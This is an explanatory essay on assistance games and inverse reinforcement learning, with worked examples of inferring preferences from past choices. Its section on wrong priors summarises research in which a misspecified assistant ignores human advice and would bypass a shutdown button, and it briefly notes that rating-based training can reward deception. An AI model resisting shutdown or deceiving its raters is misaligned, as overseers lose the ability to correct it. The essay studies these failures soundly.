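# Learning what a person wants from their past decisions: assistance games under partial observability

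## Hidden preferences and visible choices

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one party acting for another without knowing exactly what the other wants. Its two players, a human and an assistant, are both scored by how well the outcome satisfies the human's preferences. Only the human knows those preferences, so the assistant has to infer them, mostly from what the human does. The assistant could be a kitchen robot, a program that files documents or a newly hired housekeeper, and the mathematics would be the same.

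The assistant usually has a record of the person's past decisions. Such records are plentiful but harder to interpret than they look, because a decision depends on what the person believed as well as what she wanted. A woman who leaves home without an umbrella may not mind the rain, but she may also have read a forecast of sunshine or forgotten the umbrella. Partial observability means that a decision-maker sees only signals of the state of the world, not the state itself. In an assistance game, the assistant may not know what the person knew, and the person may not see everything the assistant has done.

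An assistant can use the record of a person's past decisions in two ways. It can infer what she wanted and pursue that by whatever means it has, or it can just learn to predict what she would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the same divide through economics and machine learning. Inferring preferences requires assuming that people choose well, which prediction does not, but it gives answers about situations the record doesn't cover. The paper's example is the Danish tax on new cars, which had varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners want and used those estimates to compute how they would behave under tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

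### The vocabulary of decisions

Most work on this problem starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a model of someone making repeated decisions in a world partly governed by chance. At each step the world is in some state s. The decision-maker picks an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.) The reward function R represents the person's preferences by giving a number to each combination of state and action, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. Drawbacks count as negative rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward at the next step is worth relative to the same reward now.

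A policy π is a rule for behaving, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. To compare actions one has to look past the immediate reward, since a cheap action today may lead somewhere expensive. The usual device is the value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that a decision-maker can expect from taking a now and acting as well as possible ever after:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

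The sum is over all possible next states, and V(s′) is the largest Q of any action available in s′. The definition is circular, but in a finite problem with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies it.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker receives an observation o whose probability depends on the hidden state s. She keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation. Her policy assigns actions to beliefs instead of states.

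The preference parameters θ in R(s, a; θ) determine which of many possible reward functions this person has. The assistant cannot observe θ, so it treats θ as another hidden part of the state.

### Ada's umbrella

Each morning Ada either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Carrying it lowers her utility by 1, whether or not it rains. If she leaves it and it rains, she gets wet, which lowers her utility by w. If she leaves it and the day stays dry, she loses nothing. The forecast chance of rain is p. The assistant starts with a probability of one half that w is 2 (a soaking is a nuisance to her) and one half that w is 10 (she hates it).

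So w corresponds to θ. Whether it will rain is a state that Ada cannot see, and p is her belief that it will. The assistant has a separate belief about w. Taking the umbrella today doesn't affect tomorrow's weather, so only that day's rewards matter. Taking it has value −1, and leaving it has expected value −pw. If Ada never made mistakes, she would take the umbrella whenever pw exceeded 1. With w = 2, she would take it when the chance of rain was above one in two, and with w = 10, when it was above one in ten.

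People are less tidy than that, and the commonest way to allow for it is the Boltzmann choice rule. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value):

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here the sum runs over all the options a′. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all of the probability. With only two options the formula shrinks to the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), applied to the difference in value:

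P(take) = σ(β(pw − 1))

The example keeps β at 1. Under this rule, the worse a mistake is, the less often Ada makes it. At p = 0.5, an Ada with w = 10 goes out without her umbrella on about 2 mornings in 100. An Ada with w = 2 does so on half of all mornings, because the two choices are equally good for her.

The formula can also describe people who make no mistakes. Rawat and Rust show that economists derived it by assuming that people always take their best option but act partly on considerations that an observer cannot see. If those considerations follow the extreme value distribution, the observer cannot distinguish their choices from those of a Boltzmann-rational person. The record would be the same whether Ada forgot the umbrella on Tuesday or left it behind because she had a sore shoulder and did not want to carry anything.

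Now let the assistant see the forecast too. One morning p is 0.5 and Ada takes the umbrella. If w is 10, the probability of that was σ(4) = 0.98; if w is 2, it was σ(0) = 0.50. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened:

P(w = 10 | take) = (0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5) = 0.66

Repeated observations are easier to follow using odds. Each "take" at this forecast multiplies the odds on w = 10 by 0.98/0.50, or about 1.96. Three multiply them by about 7.6, which brings the probability to 0.88. This assumes that, for a given w, slips on different mornings are independent. A "leave" is much stronger evidence than a "take", because Ada would hardly ever leave the umbrella if w were 10. After three mornings with the umbrella, a single morning without it drops the probability from 0.88 to 0.21.

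How much a choice reveals also depends on the forecast. Each row below starts from even odds.

| Chance of rain | P(take) if w = 2 | P(take) if w = 10 | P(w = 10) after one "take" | P(w = 10) after one "leave" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.9997 | 0.59 | 0.001 |

Carrying an umbrella on a morning of near-certain rain is weak evidence, since either Ada would probably carry one. The last figure in the bottom row should look suspicious, because it gives odds of about 900 to 1 after one forgotten umbrella. The odds are that extreme because of the value of β. At β = 0.1, the same lapse would move the probability only from 0.50 to 0.39. The assistant's assumption about how preferences and beliefs turn into actions is its human model, and a mistake in that model distorts the assistant's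 conclusion.

The assistant needs its belief about w to decide how to act. Suppose it packs Ada's bag on a day when the chance of rain is 0.15. At even odds on w, the average loss from a soaking is 6, so leaving the umbrella out has an expected loss of 0.9, less than the loss of 1 from carrying it. If the assistant had first watched her take the umbrella once at p = 0.5, the average would be 7.3 and the expected loss 1.1, so it should pack the umbrella.

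### Origins

Economists met this problem first. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states, thereby "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). This approach became known as revealed preference. Its basic consistency condition is that someone who chooses X when Y is available must not choose Y and reject X on another occasion when both are available. The encyclopedia gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. Her choices are reasonable, but they violate the condition.

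Most economists did not follow Samuelson in defining preferences without reference to mental states. Philosophers think these economists were right, partly because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student chooses a university course by what she expects it to lead to, so her choice alone does not show how she values the results. Similarly, Ada might take her umbrella on Monday but leave it at home on Tuesday, only because the forecast has changed. If we defined her preferences by her choices, we would have to conclude that they had reversed overnight.

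Machine learning researchers started with the opposite problem, finding the best behaviour for a given reward. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, so someone must first write down the reward function. This is easy for chess but hard for scrambling an egg, and a plausible guess can go badly wrong. A vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Two years later, Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They found that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal; a reward of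 zero for everything, for example, makes any behaviour optimal. As a rule of thumb, they preferred a reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Later researchers replaced the perfect expert with a Boltzmann-rational one. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

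Helping someone takes more than knowing what she wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) models the helper's task as a POMDP whose hidden state is the other person's goal. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) named this kind of problem the hidden-goal MDP. The goal might be the dish that someone is cooking or the folder she is looking for. The assistant sees the world and all her actions but not her goal, and each action is evidence about that goal. Her policy need not be optimal.

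Fern and colleagues (2014) proved that finding the best way to help is PSPACE-complete, even when the effects of every action are certain. Computer scientists believe that such problems have no efficient general solution. They also pointed out that the proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. In practice, their assistants used cruder methods and substantially reduced the work of volunteers in two game-like tasks and of people looking for folders on a computer.

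The assistance game went a step further by letting the human respond to being helped. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) raised two objections to using IRL to build useful machines. The first is that a robot that learns a coffee drinker's reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get some. This is easy to fix by making the human's reward the robot's objective from the start and having the robot learn what that reward is. The second, more fundamental objection is that IRL assumes the human acts as if nobody were watching. A person who wants help has reason to teach, and making her own coffee efficiently does little to show the robot where the spare filters are. Fern and colleagues had treated the human as part of the environment, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made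 her a player who chooses her own policy.

In the original assistance game, both players can see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In their partially observable assistance game (POAG), either player may see only part of the state.

### What may be hidden, and from whom

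In all of these models, the assistant does not know the person's preferences. The umbrella calculations above are the mildest case, because Ada and the assistant read the same forecast, though only Ada knows w.

The assistant may also not know the circumstances of past decisions. Suppose the record reads "take, take, leave" and nobody kept the forecasts. The assistant does not know which row of the table applies to which morning, so Ada's taking an umbrella twice could mean that she hates getting wet or that it was a rainy week. Economists have long faced this problem. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the researcher sees only some of the facts a person acted on, so someone who follows a definite rule appears to choose at random.

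Sometimes the human sees only part of what happened. Ada asks the assistant to keep a garden chair dry while she is at work, and in the evening she finds it dry. It may have stood under cover all day, or been soaked at noon and dried by five. If she praises the assistant, her praise is evidence about how the chair looked in the evening. The same gap matters for AI systems trained on human ratings. Emmons and colleagues cite a proof by Lang and colleagues (2024) that such training can reward deception when the raters have only a partial view.

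Finally, a person may not know her own preferences. If Ada has just moved from a desert town and has never been caught in cold rain, she has no idea whether her w is 2 or 10, and her first choices reflect a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes several ways preferences can be incomplete. In some cases there is one answer, which she can find by experience or reflection. In others she could settle the matter in more than one way, and nothing about her yet determines which. She may never be able to make some comparisons, such as whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A fixed w exists for the assistant to learn only when there is one answer to find, and even then Ada's first choices are weak evidence of it. The basic assistance game avoids the issue by assuming that the human knows θ from the start.

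## The assistance game

If the human knows θ, these parts are enough to define the game. They follow Emmons and colleagues' definition of a POAG, with Ada's garden chair as the example.

| Part | Symbol | Ada's garden chair |
|---|---|---|
| World states | S | Where the chair stands, whether it is wet, what the weather is doing |
| Human's actions | Aᴴ | Praise, complain, move the chair |
| Assistant's actions | Aᴬ | Cover the chair, bring it in, leave it |
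| Transitions | T | How likely each next state is, given the present state and both actions |
| Possible preferences | Θ | How much Ada might mind a damp chair, compared with a tarpaulin on the lawn |
| Reward function | R | The score of each state and pair of actions, for a given θ |
| Observations | Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ | What Ada sees in the evening; what the assistant's camera shows |
| Observation rule | O | How likely each pair of observations is, given the new state and both actions |
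| Prior | P₀ | How likely each starting state and each θ are before play begins |
| Discount factor | γ | What a dry chair tomorrow is worth today |

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players choose actions, both earn the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), the world moves to a new state, and each player gets an observation. The assistant never sees the reward it earns, since that would reveal θ. θ stays the same throughout the game and need not be a single number like Ada's w. For a programming task, *AssistanceZero* (2025) gives the example of a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

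Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has no observation sets or observation rule because θ is the only private information. In a POAG, the assistant can have private information too, so even a well-meaning assistant sometimes has a reason to withhold information.

Each player's policy can depend on all of that player's past observations and actions. A best response is the policy that gets the most reward against a given policy of the other player. An optimal pair gets the most reward of any pair of policies, which is as much as the players could get by agreeing on a plan before the human learned θ. The policies in an optimal pair are best responses to each other, but a pair can meet that condition and still do badly. For example, Ada may drop no hints because the assistant ignores them, and the assistant then gains nothing by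 attending to hints.

### The assistant's half of the problem

If the assistant has a fixed human model, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), it can treat the human as part of the environment instead of as a second player, as in the earlier work of Fern and colleagues. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) uses this step to turn the assistant's problem into a POMDP. When both the human and the assistant see the state, the conversion goes as follows.

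The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. When it takes action aᴬ, θ stays put and the world moves to s′ with probability

Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ)

where the sum runs over the human's possible actions. Averaging R over those actions in the same way gives the expected reward. The assistant then observes s′ and what the human did, and it updates its belief b about θ:

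b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

T drops out of the update because the physics of the world does not depend on what the human wants. The update is then the umbrella calculation, with the 0.98 and the 0.50 coming from the human model. Any method for solving POMDPs will produce a best response to this particular human model.

When the human sees only part of the world, her actions depend on what she has seen, so the hidden state must also include her history of observations, which grows at every step. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant for people with unreliable memories. Its hidden state includes what the person currently remembers and how limited her memory is, and the assistant decides, among other things, which past observation to remind her of. Standard planning methods often struggle with beliefs over so many possible hidden states.

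### Helping before the answer is in

An alternative to the assistance game uses two modules. The first estimates the reward function from the human's answers or behaviour, and the second maximises that estimate. Rohin Shah calls this design reward learning, and he compared it with assistance in an interview on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning.

His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot can make it now, ask her which filling she wants when she gets home, and then finish the pie. The two-module design can't represent that plan because its second module treats the estimate of her preferences as final, and so can't plan around an answer that will come later.

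Making the crust also keeps all three pies possible. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies this effect on its own, in a game where the assistant learns nothing about the reward until a fixed time, when it is told the full reward function. Before that time, the best policy trades off expected reward against the ability to do well under many of the reward functions that might be the true one.

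An assistant that learns and plans at the same time can also choose its questions by whether the answers could change what it does. Shah imagines a household robot designed only to learn the reward function. It starts by asking when its owner likes to eat dinner and ends up asking where she would prefer to hide if aliens landed. Her answer to the last question would reveal a preference but never affect the robot's actions.

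Ada's umbrella example shows how to calculate the value of asking a question. Suppose the assistant packing her bag gives even odds to w = 2 and w = 10. If the chance of rain is below 0.1, it should leave the umbrella out for either value, and if the chance is above 0.5, it should pack it for either value, so her answer is worth nothing on those days. When the chance is 0.15, the assistant without her answer leaves the umbrella out, as before, at an expected loss of 0.9. With her answer, it would leave the umbrella out if w were 2 (a loss of 0.3) and pack it if w were 10 (a loss of 1), for an average loss of 0.65. It should therefore ask if the loss to Ada from the interruption is less than 0.25. The question is worth more if there are more such mornings to come, because the assistant can use the answer again.

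The third advantage Shah gives is that an assistant can learn from what someone is in the middle of doing. When she starts collecting ingredients to bake, the assistant can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward learner could only do that the next time she bakes.

The two designs coincide in one case, when the human first only communicates and the assistant then only acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in the acting phase of such a game, the assistant should maximise the reward averaged over its belief. Shah also points out that the paper compares optimal versions of both designs and does not try to show how to build either one.

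### Choices made for an audience

Once the human is a player again, she can choose her actions to show the assistant what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a small factory. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The assistant watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Let θ be 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But an assistant that assumes she is working alone would learn from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ would be 0.25, and it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the assistant's. In the optimal solution, she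 makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55), whereas a person working alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Another experiment tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and then the robot had to navigate by itself from a random starting point. When the human acted as an ordinary expert, it drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. When the human was teaching, it visited the other good areas too, and the robot did better afterwards, even though it was running standard IRL, which doesn't account for teaching. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed that the human made a moderate number of errors. If the robot assumes random behaviour, it learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it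 assumes perfection, many different reward functions would lead to the same route.

What a choice reveals depends on whether the person expected the assistant to learn from it. Most records of past decisions come from people who had no such expectation. The LessWrong essay *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes a naive plan that alignment researchers once discussed: take a huge database of human behaviour, such as the internet, use IRL to recover a reward function from it, and train an AI to maximise that function. The assistance game was partly a response to the problems with that plan, and it replaced the database with a person who interacts with the assistant. But a real assistant will usually have both a person who can teach it and records of her past decisions, such as years of receipts, that were never meant to teach anyone.

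### Literal and pragmatic assistants

A human is pedagogic if she chooses her actions partly to influence what the assistant concludes from them. An assistant is pragmatic if it assumes she is doing this when it interprets her actions, and literal if it assumes she is acting as she would alone. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger games than earlier researchers could. In the solutions, the human was pedagogic, the assistant was pragmatic, and the human received a higher reward.

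Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how much the two kinds of assistant can differ. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

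Say the human puts her block at the side. If she wants the low shape, that was her only good move. If she wants the tall one she had two equally good moves, and would have made this one half the time. A literal assistant that began with probability b on the low shape therefore ends up with

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling because it holds even if the human never makes a mistake, so assuming a more rational human cannot raise the probability further. If b starts at 0.2, it rises only to one third, so the tall shape still seems more likely and the assistant puts the last block on top. If she had put her own block on top, the assistant would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. When b starts below one third, a person who wants the low shape cannot get it from this assistant, whatever she does.

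In general, if k actions are optimal for the true goal and m for the alternative, and the person takes an action that is optimal for both, the odds on the true goal are multiplied by m/k. These factors multiply across separate decisions, so the ceiling limits how much can be learned from one choice, but not from a long record. If exactly the same actions are optimal for both goals, however, the factor is 1, and no number of such choices helps tell the goals apart.

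Pragmatic reasoning gets past the ceiling by breaking the tie. Someone who wants the tall shape and expects a literal assistant that sometimes makes mistakes should put her block on top. That rules out the low shape, whereas a block at the side leaves some risk that the assistant will put the next one there too. If people who want the tall shape always put their block on top, a block at the side can only mean the low shape. The pragmatic assistant can therefore be certain of the shape after a single move, whatever b was.

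This works for every goal in what Lazarski and Fisac call action-separable games, where each goal has its own set of best signalling actions, these sets don't overlap, and signalling doesn't reduce the human's reward. They prove that one round of such reasoning yields an optimal pair in these games, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has. The paperclip factory doesn't meet these demanding conditions, since three actions cannot give every θ between 0 and 1 its own signal, and signalling there reduces the human's reward by 0.02.

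What if the human isn't teaching? Their probabilities also give the answer to that. With b at 0.2, these are the chances that the right shape gets built:

| | Human works as if alone | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic assistant | 60% | 100% |

The 60% comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to put their block at the side. They did not intend the placement as a signal, but the pragmatic assistant takes it as proof that they want the low shape.

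Earlier critics had doubted pragmatic robots because of this sensitivity to the human model. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to human cues whether or not its model is accurate, so the person has more control over what happens. That is a fair answer when the person is present, because after one wrong shape she can work out the convention and put her next block on top. It doesn't help with an old record, because the woman who made those decisions cannot go back and make them clearer.

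The assistant can handle this by using two models of the human. It should interpret her old record literally to set its starting belief about θ, and reason pragmatically only about what she does once she knows it is watching. However, a pedagogic human chooses her signal based on what the assistant already believes, which she can work out in the basic game because both players know the prior. If the assistant has read her old receipts without telling her, she will choose signals suited to beliefs it no longer holds.

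### The cost of solving the game

Emmons and colleagues note that finding an optimal pair for a POAG is NEXP-hard in general. No algorithm can solve every such game in time polynomial in the size of its description, and this result does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

The game is easier when both players see the whole state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the two players can then be replaced with an imaginary coordinator, who sees what both of them see and gives each a rule to follow. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of s and θ. (This differs from the assistant's POMDP because the human's policy is not yet fixed.) The human's rule must name an action for every possible θ, so with two actions and ten values of θ there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules to consider at each step. Malik and colleagues removed this exponential factor. Their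 method relies on the human having full information in this version of the game, and it also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. Even so, according to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work mostly used small grid worlds and about ten or fewer possible values of θ. Trained assistants have since handled much larger problems.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, asked whether two players could learn to play well together over many rounds. In each of T rounds, the human sees her current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds. Both then see a reward between 0 and 1. Seeing the reward makes the assistant's task easier than in the basic game, where it never does. Nothing else carries over from one round to the next.

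Their measure of success is assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned)

With α = 1, regret would compare the players' earnings with the full earnings of the best fixed pair. The paper's algorithms guarantee small regret for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, so in the long run the players earn on average at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

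The number 1 − 1/e comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's policy is like a menu that lists one response for each action the human might take. The human picks whatever suits her preference that day, so a new item adds less when the menu already has many good ones. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies, too many to check individually. Efficient methods for choosing a menu with diminishing returns guarantee only 1 − 1/e of the best total. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any larger α, no efficient algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than T unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

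If the two players learn separately, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, it grows roughly as T^(1/2), the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret per round after T = 10,000 rounds is 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

These guarantees allow the human's preferences to change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. This condition matters a good deal for real assistants, because a person who grows fond of whatever the assistant keeps serving her breaks it. The paper proves fundamental limits on what anyone can learn when preferences react to earlier rounds. The human must also follow her half of the algorithm, which requires a fair amount of computation.

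### If the prior or the human model is wrong

Assistance games were attractive partly because they seemed to produce assistants that accept correction. If the assistant is unsure what the human wants, her reaching for the off switch is evidence that it was about to do something bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2017 that an uncertain assistant has an incentive to obey a human who gives optimal instructions.

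Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the proof assumes an assistant with no mistakes in its reward function or prior. The off switch is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and in those cases the programmers may well have made such a mistake.

His counterexample is a small game in which θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action earns 1. A risky action earns 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one game out of ten, the programmers have got a sign wrong, so the assistant thinks that the risky action earns either 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever it believes about θ, so the human's advice, which is only evidence about θ, makes no difference. In 5% of games the risky action earns −50. This lowers the average by 2.5 per game, which is more than the human can make up in the other games, since she never earns more than 2. Adding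 a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty assistant has no incentive to obey it.

If the programmers hard-wire the assistant to shut down on command, the human can earn 0.9 on average by recommending the safe action and pressing the button when the assistant ignores her. But the faulty assistant will bypass the button if it can.

A bad prior does the same damage but is harder to notice. Suppose Ada's w is 10 but her assistant has only ever considered 2 and 3. Every morning it watches her, it becomes more confident in 3, the closer of the two. On a day with a 0.3 chance of rain, it doesn't pack the umbrella, because it expects a loss of 0.9 when the true figure is 3. If she tells it to pack the umbrella, it can treat that as a slip, since under its model an Ada with w = 3 would choose the umbrella on almost half of such mornings anyway. More evidence cannot correct the error, because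 the assistant started with a probability of zero for w = 10, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

There is a serious case for letting an assistant sometimes disobey. Milli and colleagues (2017) proved that departing from the human's recommendations does not lower her expected reward if the assistant's belief about θ is correct. A person who makes a mistake is better off with an assistant that doesn't copy it. Carey accepts the theorem but points out that this condition fails in his examples.

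Another reply is to make the assistant uncertain about more things. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that keeps a belief about the person's biases as well as her reward function, and updates both as it watches her. A wrong model of the person can do harm. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), people who were still learning what they liked could end up worse off with an assistant that ignored their learning than with no assistant at all. Carey answers that nobody can compute with every possible world and set of values, so programmers will have to leave things out, and the assistant will resist correction about whatever they leave out. He makes the same objection to a proposal by Milli and colleagues, in which the assistant obeys for a trial period and then checks how well its model predicts the human, which catches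 some errors but not all.

He prefers an off switch that depends on as little as possible, ideally only one small piece of verified code. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) gave three conditions that together guarantee that such an assistant does no harm on average. The assistant shuts down when told to. It makes sure that the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, carrying on would be worse. It also never lets a situation arise in which shutting down would itself do harm. They knew of no algorithm that gave a system an incentive to accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

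The second of these conditions depends on what the human can see. The Berkeley dissertation *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* revisits the earlier guarantees about off switches and shows that partial observability makes it harder to design an assistant that lets people switch it off. An assistant that has seen something the human hasn't may have a good reason to keep going, but to her it looks the same as an assistant whose objective has the wrong sign.

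## Inferring a reward function from past decisions

An assistant has to turn a record of someone's decisions into a belief about θ before it can act on the record. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm does this by starting with a candidate reward function, computing how someone with that reward function would behave, comparing this with the record and adjusting the candidate. Computing the behaviour is slow because a person's choice now depends on its later consequences, and most algorithms have to solve this planning problem again for every candidate. We assume for now that the assistant saw everything the person saw and has the right human model.

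### Rewards that fit the record

Ng and Russell's method, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from a person who never makes a mistake. The assistant knows her policy π and the transition probabilities T, and each state has an unknown reward. Her policy is optimal if, in every state s, no action a leads to a better future than the action π(s) that she takes:

Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

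Here V(s′) is the total discounted reward she would get by following her policy from s′ onwards. It is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states she would pass through, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a fast, standard technique, can then find the solution that scores best on a chosen measure.

Suppose Ada can spend each hour of her Saturday at home, in a café or in the library, and can get from any of them to any other. She always goes to the café and stays there. The inequalities then require only that the café's reward be at least as high as the other two, so even setting all three rewards to zero satisfies them. To choose among the possibilities, Ng and Russell cap the size of each reward and maximise the total margin by which her actions beat the next best ones, minus a penalty λ times the total size of the rewards. With a cap of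 1, γ at 0.9 and no penalty, the program gives the café 1 and the other two places −1. At λ = 2 it gives the café 1 and the others 0, because the penalty favours reward functions that are nonzero in few states. At λ = 4 it gives all three places 0, because any nonzero reward would add more to the penalty than to the margin.

This method works poorly when the person makes mistakes. If Ada once walks home from the café and the program has to treat that as optimal too, the café and her home must have equal rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a broader criticism by Ziebart and colleagues (2010) that margin methods rely on the observed behaviour being clearly better than the alternatives. Real behaviour is noisy, and the reward function always omits some things that the person cared about.

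### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect decision-maker with a Boltzmann-rational one. Their method is the umbrella calculation applied to a whole record of decisions:

P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × Π [exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))]

The product runs over every decision in the record, and each Q includes the consequences of the action. With two possible values of θ, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. With thousands of unknown rewards, there are too many possible values of θ to list, so the algorithm samples them. At each step it changes θ slightly, recomputes Q and compares the probabilities of the new and old values. If the new value is more probable, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the new value with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the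 old one's. The share of steps it spends near a value approximates the probability that θ is near that value.

The result is a belief, which the assistance game needs. The assistant packing Ada's bag at a 0.15 chance of rain had to average over w, so a single best guess would not have been enough. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's linear program finds the single most probable reward function under one particular prior, and so implicitly assumes that most of a person's rewards are close to zero.

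### Matching the averages

Maximum-entropy IRL describes each course of action by a few measurable features, such as the length of a route, and gives each feature a weight in θ. The probability of a route is proportional to exp(θ · f), where θ · f is the weighted sum of the route's features. Of all the probability distributions over routes with the same average features as the record, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

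To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly moves them in the direction that makes the record more probable. That direction, the gradient, is simple:

gradient = average features in the record − average features the model expects

Suppose Ada has three ways to walk to work.

| Route | Length (km) | Of which in a park (km) | Share of Ada's walks | Model at the start | After one step | At the end |
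|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Park | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Ring road | 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

In the record, Ada's average walk is 2.5 km long, with 0.8 km of park. With both weights at zero, the model assigns equal probability to all three routes and predicts averages of 2.67 km and 0.67 km. The gradient is the recorded averages minus the predicted ones, or −0.17 for length and +0.13 for park. Adding it to the weights makes long routes slightly less attractive and parks slightly more so. The model now predicts 2.66 km and 0.75 km, which is closer to the record, and the algorithm repeats the step until the averages agree. The weights end at −1.61 per kilometre and +0.69 per kilometre of park, so for Ada a kilometre of park makes up for about 430 metres of extra walking.

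A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, computing each junction's value from the values of the junctions after it. It then works forwards from the start, computing how often drivers would use each street under the model. Rawat and Rust report that when Ziebart and colleagues introduced the method in 2008, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' paths in held-out data.

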